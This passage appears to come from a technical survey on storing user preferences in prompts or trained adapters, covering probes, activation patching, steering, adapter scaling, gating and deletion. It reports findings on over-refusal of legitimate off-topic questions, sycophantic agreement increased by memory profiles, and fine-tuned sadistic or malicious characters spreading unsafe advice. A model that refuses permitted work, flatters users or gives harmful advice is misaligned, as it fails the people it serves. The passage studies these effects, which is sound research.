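The contradiction test for our user needs at least two kinds of message. "Answer the way you normally would" should still get short answers if the adapter has made brevity the default. "Explain this one in full" should get a long answer, and the reply after that should be short again. Experimenters should report the two results separately, because a short answer to the first message is a success but a short answer to the second is a failure. The second result matters more for an adapter than for a profile, because an operator can scale an adapter down, but the user can usually override it only through what she writes.

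In a gentler test, Maiya and colleagues told their models to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and had a judge work out which they had picked. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after each had learned the same loving character. An experimenter could let the personalised model choose between "concise" and "thorough" in the same way, to find its inclination without asking it to describe itself.

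For length, the useful quantity is how much of the difference from the default disappears, since the default may change during a conversation too:

fade = 1 − (difference from the default after t rounds / difference at the start)

The long-dialogue studies leave out the comparison in this invented example. Suppose the untrained model without a profile gives short answers 50% of the time at the start and 54% after 50 rounds. With the profile, it goes from 90% to 70%, so the difference from that baseline shrinks from 40 points to 16, a fade of 60%. The adapter without the profile goes from 88% to 84%, so its difference from the same baseline shrinks from 38 points to 30, a fade of 21%.

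The earlier replies in these conversations should come from the untrained model without a profile, as in the "Tell me more" test. Otherwise a model can copy its own short answers from the conversation without having absorbed anything. This confound is easy to remove, though copying doesn't always happen. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that reverted after losing the system-level description of their character, even though the conversation still contained it.

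A format test could put one request in four settings: an ordinary chat, a chat without the usual template, an email drafted in chat, and an email written by an agent. The experimenter has to ask the user beforehand where her preference applies. She may want short, informal explanations but still expect a formal email to her manager, in which case a model that scored low on emails would be behaving correctly.

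Tests on unrelated tasks show what else the training changed. In Maiya and colleagues' results, Qwen with the loving character fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and rose from 59.5% to 70.0% on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, although they consider the malicious character the only one that notably affected general ability. *Character training side effects* finds that most trained models acquire the intended values, but that other values change too. For our user, the unrelated tasks should include mathematics, code and the tax question for which she needs the details, with another user's adapter as a control.

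All four tests need a separate control for length. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote first replies that were 71 characters longer than those from models without that training, and longer conversations received higher ratings. Training on what users like may therefore push a model towards long answers even while it learns that a particular user dislikes them.

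## What probes and interventions show inside the model

The tests so far have relied on a model's answers to judge where it holds a preference, apart from a comparison of hidden states in one Sokoban experiment. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally, which include hidden states. Activations might show how the model processes a profile, and whether a preference takes the same internal form when it comes from the prompt as when it comes from the weights. Most of the relevant experiments again used assistant characters.

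### Linear probes and causal interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for brevity, experimenters could give an untrained model many requests, half with a profile asking for short answers and half with one asking for long answers, and record the activations h at the last token of each prompt. They would then fit a list of numbers w and a constant b so that

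score = w · h + b

is positive for the first half and negative for the second. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding up the results. If h had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, activations of (0.9, 0.3) would score 1.5 and activations of (0.2, 0.8) would score −0.4. Real activations have thousands of numbers.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A model that ignores profiles still processes the words "short answers", so a probe could detect the request perfectly while the model writes 400 words. A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information by changing the activations as the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Researchers can copy in activations from a run with a different prompt (activation patching), switch off a component (masking),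 or add a multiple of w to the activations (steering).

### How a model reads an identity in the prompt

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the effect of a single word through both kinds of layer. They told a one-billion-parameter Llama model that it was, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student", and gave it 14,024 multiple-choice questions.

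They then took pairs of identities and selected the questions that the model answered correctly with the first identity but incorrectly with the second. They ran the model with the second identity, replaced one layer's output with the same layer's output from the run with the first identity, and measured how much the correct option gained relative to the others.

Replacing the output of MLP layers 1 to 3 or attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In the first MLP layer, replacing the output only at the identity word had almost as much effect as replacing it at every token. The early layers had no direct effect on the answer, so their influence must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLP layers build the meaning of the identity word and the middle attention layers then use it to shape the answer. In support of this, changing the early layers'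 output also changed how strongly some later components attended to the identity word.

Overall, negative identities such as "bad student" lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones, so the model was probably close to undecided on many of the selected questions. The identity was also a single word describing the model itself, whereas a user profile may be several sentences about someone else.

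Profiles of different lengths also can't be matched token for token. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by copying activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model has already gathered information from the rest. The choice of patching method can affect the result, though. In tests of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found no strong peak in the middle MLP layers when patching one layer at a time, but a clear peak when patching several layers together and using random noise to disrupt the original prompt. The layers that Poonia and Jain identified may therefore depend partly on how they ran the test.

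### Masking attention heads

Each attention layer contains many heads, which work in parallel and can draw on different parts of the prompt. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that matter most when a model writes for a particular user. They put the user's profile in the prompt, masked one head at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted what the user had actually written:

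contribution of a head = average of (loss with the head masked − loss with all heads working)

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token of the user's text. If masking a head raises it from 2.0 to 2.3, the head's contribution is 0.3.

A few heads had large contributions for each user, and different users' top heads overlapped very little. Zhang and colleagues used these heads to strengthen personalisation, much as *Context Steering* did, but with the heads masked in the second run instead of the profile removed:

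new score = (1 + γ) · score with all heads − γ · score with the heads masked

Choosing heads at random gave worse results, so the choice of heads mattered. But the gains were uneven. On film tags, a Qwen model reached an accuracy of 0.390 with this method, compared with at most 0.241 with three other methods of adjusting a model's output. On paper titles, this method had the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the four for all three models tested. In a human evaluation of 100 headlines, annotators preferred its output in 40% of cases and a rival method's in 34%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

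Zhang and colleagues describe these heads as encoding the user's preferences. The contribution score can't establish this, because the profile was in the prompt throughout. A head that copies important words from an article into its headline would also score highly, even if it never used the profile. Measuring each head's contribution again without the profile would help separate such heads from those that use the profile. For example, if masking a head raises the loss by 0.3 with the profile and 0.02 without it, the head probably helps the model use the profile, but if the loss rises by 0.3 both times, the head is useful for the task in general.

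Even a head that passes this check does not necessarily store anything about the user. The same weights served every user, so the differences came from the input text. The low overlap between users may also be partly noise. Experimenters could test this by splitting one user's examples in half and seeing whether both halves yield the same heads.

### One preference vector for several characters

If a model represents preferences from the prompt and preferences stored in its weights in the same way, a probe trained on one kind should work on the other. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, but it studies which tasks a model chooses to do, and these are the preferences of the assistant character, not of a user.

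Researchers had a model choose between many pairs of tasks and used its choices to estimate a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activations at the end of each task description. For the default assistant, the correlation between predicted and estimated scores on new tasks was 0.87 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.94 for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model.

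Next, they used prompts to give Gemma six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character, and applied the default assistant's probe to each. If the probe had learned only the default assistant's preferences, its predictions should correlate with a character's preferences no more strongly than the assistant's preferences do. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, but +0.243 with the probe's predictions. The probe's correlation was also the higher of the two for the other five characters.

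The probe's list of numbers, which the researchers call the preference vector, also influenced choices. When they added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the characters chose the first task about 95% of the time. When they swapped the two, the characters chose that task about 5% of the time. The vector could push even the evil character towards helpful tasks, so it was not simply making the model follow its character prompt more closely.

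In a test resembling a small edit to a user profile, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character, for example from being fascinated by a subject to finding it dull. On Gemma, the task that matched the edit ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons of the probe's scores. So the probe could detect one preference among many other details, although the biography described the model rather than its user.

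The probe's correlation with the evil character's choices was still low, and probes were biased towards the character they had been trained on. A conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas", but the evidence better fits the full paper's weaker claim that some preference information transfers.

### Characters trained into the weights

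Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, using 1,485 examples. Half came from a sadistic character, some with its description in the prompt and some without, and the rest contained harmful medical and financial advice. A probe trained on the default assistant predicted the sadist's preferences with a correlation of −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the assistant's preferences with a correlation of 0.05. Each probe predicted its own character's preferences much better, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist.

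Gilg and colleagues contrast these near-zero results with typical correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between prompted characters, and suggest that fine-tuning created a partly separate set of preferences. But the higher figures come from Gemma, and the preference vector had not steered choices on Qwen the way it did on Gemma. They also measured the sadist with its character description in the prompt, so the experiment didn't compare a prompt with weights alone.

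The paper also doesn't give the baseline used in the main experiment, which here would be the correlation between the sadist's preferences and the default assistant's. The sadist's preferences by topic were roughly the reverse of the default assistant's. If the correlation was −0.5, a probe correlation of −0.10 would be well above the baseline, as with the evil character.

Another experiment in the same paper points the other way. With the adapters that Maiya and colleagues released for Llama and no character description in the prompt, the untrained model's probe beat the baseline for all 11 characters. The comparison slightly favours the probe because the researchers picked the best layer for each character. The table shows the three characters whose preferences differed most clearly from the default.

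| Character | Source | Correlation with the default's preferences | Probe's correlation with the character's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, Gemma 27B | Prompt | −0.146 | +0.243 |
| Secretly malicious, Llama 8B | Adapter | −0.14 | +0.25 |
| Sadist, Qwen 122B | Fine-tuning and prompt | Not reported | −0.10 |

Preferences stored in the weights can therefore share a representation with the default assistant's preferences, at least in a small model. It is unclear whether they usually do, because the sadist and the Llama characters differed in model, size and training method.

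A test for our user would hold these constant. Experimenters could train a brevity probe on one model using profiles in the prompt, then apply it to the same model with her adapter and no profile. An adapter for someone who likes long answers would be the control. Her profile and her adapter would both lead to short answers, so a probe near the output might detect only that the model is about to write one, even if the earlier processing was completely different. The experimenters would therefore need to check several layers.

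### What Darwin would say and what the model treats as true

Training a model to play a character can also change what it says without much changing what it represents as true. *when role playing do models believe what they say* tested this with 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin and a generic Athenian chronicler, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 800 true and 800 false statements as a truth probe, and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

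The main comparison was between false statements that the character would have believed and false statements that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If training only made the model treat falsehoods in general as more plausible, scores for both kinds should move equally towards 1. If it moved the model towards Darwin's worldview, scores for the first kind should move further. The researchers wrote 120 statements of each kind for each character, matched by topic.

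The study compared Open Character Training, which had produced characters that were hard to dislodge in Maiya and colleagues' tests, with ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. It also had the model assert something its character believed, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A separate question tested whether the model would reason from the claim.

| Model and training | Probe shift for beliefs of the era, relative to other falsehoods | Defends the belief | Reasons from it |
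|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, ordinary fine-tuning | −0.03 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 70B, character training | +0.20 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | +0.05 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 8B, character training | +0.09 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced convincing characters but barely changed the truth probe's readings. In one exchange quoted in *when role playing do models believe what they say*, the fine-tuned Darwin asserts that the aether exists, then backs down when challenged, explaining, still in character, that he is no physicist. Character training raised the readings more, especially in the larger model, but they stayed well below the reading for the average true statement.

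Both kinds of trained model had the character's description in their prompts during these tests, so the results show the combined effect of training and prompting. The tests would have to be repeated without the description to find out how much of the shift remains.

The measured shift also depends on the probe. Training can change the direction in which a model represents truth, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. The shift for character training on Llama was 0.20 with the new probe, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction but a reset scale. To test whether the new probe was detecting the topic instead of truth, they also removed the direction that best separated a character's beliefs from other falsehoods, and 61% of the shift remained. The change is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

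It is even less clear what the probe measures. The researchers acknowledge that it may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text. Outdated science tends to sound more plausible than an invented falsehood, even when the topics match. Comparing each statement before and after training helps, because the statement's initial plausibility then largely cancels out. But training could still make period language seem more likely without changing anything that could reasonably be called a belief.

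Control tests also suggest caution about results for characters created by examples in the prompt. On Llama, 32 biographical facts about the right person gave the character's beliefs an advantage of 0.88 on the probe's raw scale, but facts about other historical people gave 0.67, so most of the effect apparently came from facts about historical figures in general. On Qwen, only facts about the right person had a clear positive effect.

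A preference for short answers is neither true nor false, so a truth probe can't test whether a model has absorbed it. An unchanged probe reading is not evidence against absorption, because the user's adapter could make every answer short without changing what the model represents as true.

### Combining internal evidence with the removal test

Internal methods can help with two weaknesses of the removal test. One is that deleting a profile can make the prompt unfamiliar to the model, which may have lowered tuned model A's score. Experimenters could leave the profile in place and mask the attention heads that help the model use it. The masking works if the untrained model then stops giving short answers. If a tuned model still gives them with those heads masked, its weights are probably supplying the preference, although other heads may have taken over from the masked ones. Masking the same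 number of random heads would show how much masking alone harms the model.

The other weakness is that deleting the text may also delete the cue that retrieves a preference from the weights, as with the name "Serena Williams". Suppose researchers train a model with a meaningless ID tag for each user. If a probe can detect our user's preference for brevity in the activations at her tag, before the request appears, the information must come from the weights, because the tag contains no information about that preference. Poonia and Jain's results suggest looking in the early layers first. The model could still fail to use what the probe finds, so the researchers would also need to copy those activations into a run with another user's tag and see whether the answers get shorter.

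Removal tests and probes can't replace each other, because a removal test doesn't show how the model arrives at its short answers and a probe doesn't measure whether our user would like them. Both need another user's adapter as a control. In the truth study, the two kinds of evidence agreed only loosely. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, but the average correlation within a character was 0.21.

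Masking heads or reading activations requires control over the running model. Zhang and colleagues note that this control is not available for models offered only through an API (a connection for sending requests and receiving answers). Anyone outside the company that runs such a model has to rely on its answers.

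## Changing, overriding and removing a preference after training

Suppose our user starts a degree and now wants long, thorough explanations. If her old preference is a line in her profile, someone can rewrite the line. If it is in an adapter, the operator can turn the adapter down or replace it. The operator may also have merged the adapter, which means adding its weight changes Δ to the model's own weights W and saving only the result:

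W′ = W + Δ

A merged model avoids the small amount of extra computation needed to run a separate adapter, but the operator can't tell from W′ alone which part of each weight came from her replies. The same is true of a fully fine-tuned model.

### Inspecting a preference

Anyone with access to a profile can read it to see what the model receives, but finding out what the model does with it requires a removal test.

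An adapter is a list of numbers that nobody can read in this way, so the operator has to compare the model's behaviour with and without it. For any answer y, the comparison is

log p(y|x; W + Δ) − log p(y|x; W)

This is the log-ratio used earlier to measure a profile's effect, with the adapter in place of the profile. If the ratio is positive for short replies and negative for long ones, the adapter favours brevity. Repeating the calculation for recipes, emails and tax questions would show whether it favours brevity in each.

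The same comparison works for a merged model if the operator kept the original weights, since W′ − W recovers Δ. Without the original weights, the operator has no baseline and can't easily tell a learned preference from the model's ordinary style. Asking the model is a poor substitute, as the character interviews in *ANIMASK* showed.

### Overriding a trained-in default with a system prompt

Our user can ask for one full explanation, or the operator can put that request in the system prompt. But if the weights strongly favour short answers, the instruction may have too little effect. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, studied this problem with the helpful, knowledgeable assistant manner that nearly all chat models have by default. In their example, a model playing a six-year-old still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius.

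Their remedy is a form of contrastive decoding that applies the *Context Steering* calculation to two system prompts. It takes the model's token scores z with the target prompt s and exaggerates how they differ from its scores with a default prompt d, such as "You are a helpful assistant":

new score = z(s) + α · [z(s) − z(d)]

Suppose the first token decides whether our user gets a long answer, and a merged model starts one 12% of the time by default and 40% of the time when the system prompt asks for full explanations. The instruction then multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 4.9. Setting α to 1 multiplies them by 4.9 again, which raises the probability to 77%, and setting α to 2 raises it to 94%. If the instruction had made no difference, the multiplier would be 1 and no value of α would help, so the method only strengthens instructions that the model already follows at least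 weakly.

Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model told to play a weak student still answered 91% of maths problems correctly with the prompt alone. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. When the same model wrote as someone of a given age, its text missed the target reading level by 3.4 school grades with the prompt alone and by 1.8 at α = 2. Setting α to 1 improved all five models' strict accuracy on instructions that a program can check, such as length limits, by 1.1 to 8.5 points. Setting it to 2 made four of them less accurate than with the prompt alone.

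Strong settings also had side effects. The Qwen model's accuracy as a good student fell from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2. In another test, the system prompt restricted the model to one subject, such as medicine. At α = 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 61% of off-topic questions, up from 18%, but it accepted only 73% of legitimate ones, down from 99%. Acceptance fell for all five models, although Dong and colleagues write at one point that it stayed stable or increased.

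A more specific contrast largely avoided this problem. The researchers replaced the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, which was answering every question regardless of the assistant's role. At α = 3, Llama then refused 63% of off-topic questions while accepting 96% of legitimate ones. It still refused only 5% of disguised off-topic questions. For our user, the equivalent would be to contrast a prompt asking for full explanations with one asking for short answers. The operator needs access to the model's token scores and roughly twice the computation.

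### Prompting and activation steering across 50 behaviours

An operator who can run the model can also change its activations directly. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared this with prompting on 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, they took the average difference in a Llama model's activations between prompts calling for it and prompts calling for its opposite or for neutral behaviour. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answers. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

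| Behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. In their tests of steering strength, however, stock characters and formatting habits reached higher peak scores than personality traits, which fits that conclusion less well. Among the formatting habits, double spacing was easy to steer, but steering often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

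Steering also lowered answer quality. Steered answers scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers scored 79 and 82 for relevance on two models and about 88 for coherence. These averages cover all trials, so they may include stronger settings than anyone would use in a product. Past a moderate strength, the steered behaviour also weakened as the answers became incoherent.

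The study includes fine-tuning as a third method, but the reported results compare only prompting and steering, so an operator can't tell from them whether an adapter would have done better than either. For a request as easy to put into words as "explain this in full", the results support trying a prompt first.

### Scaling, inverting and combining adapters

An adapter has a simple control of its own, which is to multiply its weight changes by a number s before adding them:

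W + s · Δ

Scaling an adapter means adding s times its weight changes, Δ, to the original weights, W. At s = 1 the changes apply in full, at 0.5 they are half as large, and at 0 the model is the original one. A negative s moves the weights in the opposite direction. Two adapters can be combined as W + s₁Δ₁ + s₂Δ₂. The weight changes are exactly proportional to s, but the resulting changes in the model's behaviour may not be.

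Researchers used a version of Open Character Training, the method Maiya and colleagues used for assistant characters, to train ten adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each was meant to raise or lower one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Every adapter changed its target trait the most but also changed other traits somewhat. Combining an adapter that lowered conscientiousness with one that raised extraversion changed those two traits about as much as each adapter did alone, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

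Reversing an adapter's effect by multiplying it by −1 also worked. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model becomes increasingly frustrated when it faces impossible problems, and inverting the adapter that raised neuroticism had a similar calming effect to using the adapter trained to lower it. But stronger settings damaged general ability. If each adapter at full strength counts as 1, Llama's scores on a broad knowledge test tended to fall once the combined strength of five adapters exceeded about 2. Larger models tolerated stronger settings.

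For our user, halving her adapter's strength might give medium-length answers. Inverting an adapter trained on short, informal replies would be riskier, because it would probably make answers long and stiff and would also reverse whatever else the adapter had learned from her.

The training method itself also changed the model's behaviour. A control adapter that was supposed to leave all five traits alone changed how often the model apologised after a user wrongly corrected it, and the change was almost as large as with the adapter for high agreeableness. The researchers found a direction in the weights that separated all ten trait adapters from the original model, but shifting the adapters along it to try to remove the side effects destroyed the traits. Turning an adapter down therefore weakens its side effects along with the preference, but there may be no way to remove only the side effects.

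### Updating a preference

An edit to a preference stored as text takes effect with the next request, but other text may still support the old preference. A memory feature that draws on past chats could find two years of our user asking for shorter answers and only one line asking for longer ones.

Changing a preference stored in an adapter requires new training. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' SDPO experiment, a simulated user's taste changed halfway through, and further feedback reversed the learned style. Alternatively, the operator can discard the adapter and train another on recent replies, which avoids carrying over the old preference but leaves much less data to learn from.

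Further training also works on merged weights, but it has to counteract the old preference as well as teach the new one. Starting again from the original model, if it is still available, avoids having to counteract the old preference. If several users share the merged model, an update for one of them also changes the answers the others get.

### Deleting a preference

To delete a preference stored as text, the operator has to remove the saved line and anything the system might recreate it from. Otherwise, an automatic summary of old chats could restore the preference.

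Deleting an adapter's file restores the original model exactly, because the base model's weights never changed, but it doesn't undo any other training on the same user's data. LINEUP's shared bank of adapter parts or a hypernetwork such as P2P's could still be partly influenced by users whose histories helped train it, even after an operator deletes everything stored under their names.

With a merged model, the operator can subtract Δ or go back to a saved copy of W. Suppose the operator has trained the model further since merging, which added changes Δ₂. Subtracting the old adapter gives

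(W + Δ + Δ₂) − Δ = W + Δ₂

but Δ₂ came from training a model that already gave short answers, and it may not work properly without them. If neither W nor Δ survives, all the operator can do is train the model to give longer answers. This changes the behaviour without showing that the preference has gone. The inoculation experiments are a warning here, since a mild prompt could bring back hostility that the model didn't show under ordinary prompts.

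Testing whether a preference has been deleted requires a comparison model that never learned it. If the preference was for short replies, an experimenter could give both models hints, such as a few short replies or a mention of brevity, and see whether the model that supposedly lost the preference becomes brief more readily. A second check would be to retrain both models on short replies and compare how fast they learn.

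### Why a preference in the weights spreads

A model uses the same weights to answer recipe requests and tax questions, so training on one kind of request can change its answers to the other. Unless the training data includes requests where the old behaviour should remain, the loss does not penalise the model for applying the preference too widely.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) aims to make a model follow one-sentence feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss, without changing its other answers. With earlier methods, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its other answers changed. The paper's method, C3PO, uses three kinds of training prompt. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies and prompts that only resemble them, and the researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. If the feedback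 asks for code without explanation in reply to specific Python questions, the first kind includes a request to write a queue class in Python, the second a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular, and the third a question about the Haitian revolution.

The model answers all the prompts in its usual way, then revises only the in-scope answers to fit the feedback. Training combines two aims:

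loss = DPO loss (in scope) + λ₁ · imitation loss (far outside) + λ₂ · imitation loss (near)

The DPO term favours the revised answers over the originals, and the imitation terms train the model to keep giving its original answers elsewhere. C3PO followed the feedback about as well as a model with the feedback in its prompt, and reduced overgeneralisation by 30%. The prompted model had also overgeneralised.

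Stephan and colleagues also derive what the DPO term would produce if training ran to its optimum. Write p₊ for the distribution of revised answers and p₋ for that of original ones. The result can be arranged as

log p(y) = log p₊(y) + ((1 − β)/β) · [log p₊(y) − log p₋(y)] + constant

This has the same form as contrastive decoding, with α = (1 − β)/β, but applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. At β = 1, the model learns to write the revised answers. At β = 0.5, it exaggerates the revision as much as contrastive decoding does with α = 1, and at β = 0.1, as much as with α = 9. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, but this exaggeration is one way a model trained on mildly shortened answers could end up too brief.

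### Predicting how far a trait will spread

An operator might hope to limit the spread by training more gently. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found little support for this. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared in others. The two rates followed

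Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a trait that appears in 84% of answers on the training subject appears in about 54% elsewhere. If gentler training lowers the first figure to 50%, the second drops to 31%. The spread is smaller, but so is the effect that the operator wanted.

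One line fitted the pooled results well for each of 14 pairs of subjects (R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less reliable for unsafe advice (median R² of 0.67) than for sycophancy (0.94). Changing the rank of the adapter or penalising large weights barely altered the slope b.

Restricting training to three late layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice. For an OLMo model trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 0.69 with late layers, 0.82 with all layers and 1.15 with early ones. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the trait was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject. Brevity may behave more like sycophancy because it can apply to any subject, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test such a preference.

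### A gate for the adapter

Another approach lets the preference spread in the adapter and controls when the adapter is on. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, did this for assistant characters such as a writing expert or a safety monitor. Describing these characters in the prompt tended to improve style and safety but lowered accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions, from 71.6% to 68.0% in one comparison.

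Their system, PRISM, has a model answer each training request with and without a suitable character description. The same model then compares the answers in both orders, and the version with the character counts as better only if it wins both times. PRISM distils the winning answers into one adapter and trains a gate to predict from the request whether the character will help:

g(x) = σ(w · h(x)), with the adapter on if g(x) ≥ 0.5

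Here h(x) is the hidden state at the request's last token after the model's first layer. The adapter changes only later layers, so the gate receives the same input whether or not the adapter is on.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM kept factual accuracy at 71.7%, the same as the original model, while an adapter without a gate lowered it to 67.4%. With PRISM, the average over all the tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5. The gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of factual questions and roughly three quarters of safety prompts. But on Llama and Mistral models the ungated adapter barely reduced factual accuracy, so the need for a gate varies by model.

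A gate can also send too many requests to the original model. On Llama, prompting the model to act as an expert raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 52.9% to 62.0%, while PRISM left it at 52.9%. For two models trained to reason at length, the gate sent over 97% of requests to the original model, so PRISM had almost no chance to help.

A gate for our user would have to learn from her judgements, because the model's own ratings of answers would reflect general taste. The gate could then keep recipes short and tax answers long. The operator would have to keep the gate and the adapter separate, since ordinary merging would apply the adapter to every request.

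### Profiles applied where they don't belong

A preference kept in the prompt is easy to edit, but the model may still apply it to requests where it isn't relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong beat and asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that applies the preference recommends fast tracks.

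The RPEval benchmark tests whether models can tell if a stored preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or have no influence. People recognised irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and a small Qwen model 6%, although the models were prompted to check whether each preference applied. With several preferences at once, people classified all of them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%.

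Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences because they attend more closely to context. GPT-5's low score fits this explanation, but the smallest model scored lowest. There is stronger evidence that all four models overused the profile.

Their remedy has the model consider what the user would have written if she had wanted the preference applied. For a possible intention i, request q and stored preferences m, it approximates

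P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m)

If a user who wanted music with a strong beat would have said so, a request that doesn't mention one is evidence against that intention. The model ranks the intentions on each factor, without calculating these probabilities, and picks the one with the best combined rank. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this method handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. Reminding the model to check whether preferences applied lowered the figure to 13%, so a line such as "use this only when relevant" is not a reliable safeguard.

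### Agreement with users whose profile is in the prompt

A profile can also make a model less likely to contradict its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. Memory profiles produced the largest increases in overly agreeable answers, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reflected users' viewpoints more closely only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately.

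*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification, because agreement isn't always a fault. Putting a simulated user's profile directly before such a claim raised the rate of agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, which suggests that the match between the profile and the claim mattered, not the presence of personal text. The researchers wrote each claim to elicit agreement with that particular user, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

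The profile added 3.9 points instead of 7.0 when 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated it from the claim. This may be the same loss of influence that makes prompted characters fade in long chats, although here it is welcome.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. An operator could detach an adapter for the same reason, but not from a merged model unless an unmerged copy is available. Neither study trained a model on a user's own data, so neither shows whether adapters cause less of this agreement with the user than profiles do.

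### Matching test results to the available controls

The tests described earlier help an operator choose between these controls. In the table, "measured" means an experiment tested the control, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the method works. Most measurements come from experiments on assistant characters or task instructions, so applying them to a user's preference is a further inference.

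| Test result | Control the operator still has | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The preference disappears when the profile is removed | Edit, omit or delete the text | Measured for omitting profiles; inferred for permanent deletion |
| The preference remains without the profile but disappears when the adapter is detached | Scale, combine or detach the adapter | Measured for personality traits; inferred for user preferences |
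| The preference remains in a merged model, and the original weights or the adapter survive | Restore the original or subtract the adapter | Inferred from the arithmetic |
| The preference remains in a merged model, and neither survives | Override it with a prompt or train further | Measured for reversing a simulated user's style; inferred for a merged model |
| An opposite instruction changes the answers, but too weakly | Strengthen it with contrastive decoding | Measured for assistant defaults by Dong and colleagues; inferred for user preferences |
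| An opposite instruction changes nothing | Scale the adapter down or retrain; contrastive decoding has nothing to amplify | Inferred from the formula |
| Restoring the profile causes context harm | Leave the profile out, or retrain with anchoring | Measured for task instructions; inferred for profiles |
| The preference affects requests it wasn't meant for | Add a gate, or retrain with examples outside its scope | Measured for expert characters by Hu and colleagues and for one-sentence feedback by Stephan and colleagues; inferred for an individual's adapter |
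| A prompted preference fades in a long chat | Move it into an adapter | Measured for one personality trait over 15 turns; inferred for user preferences |
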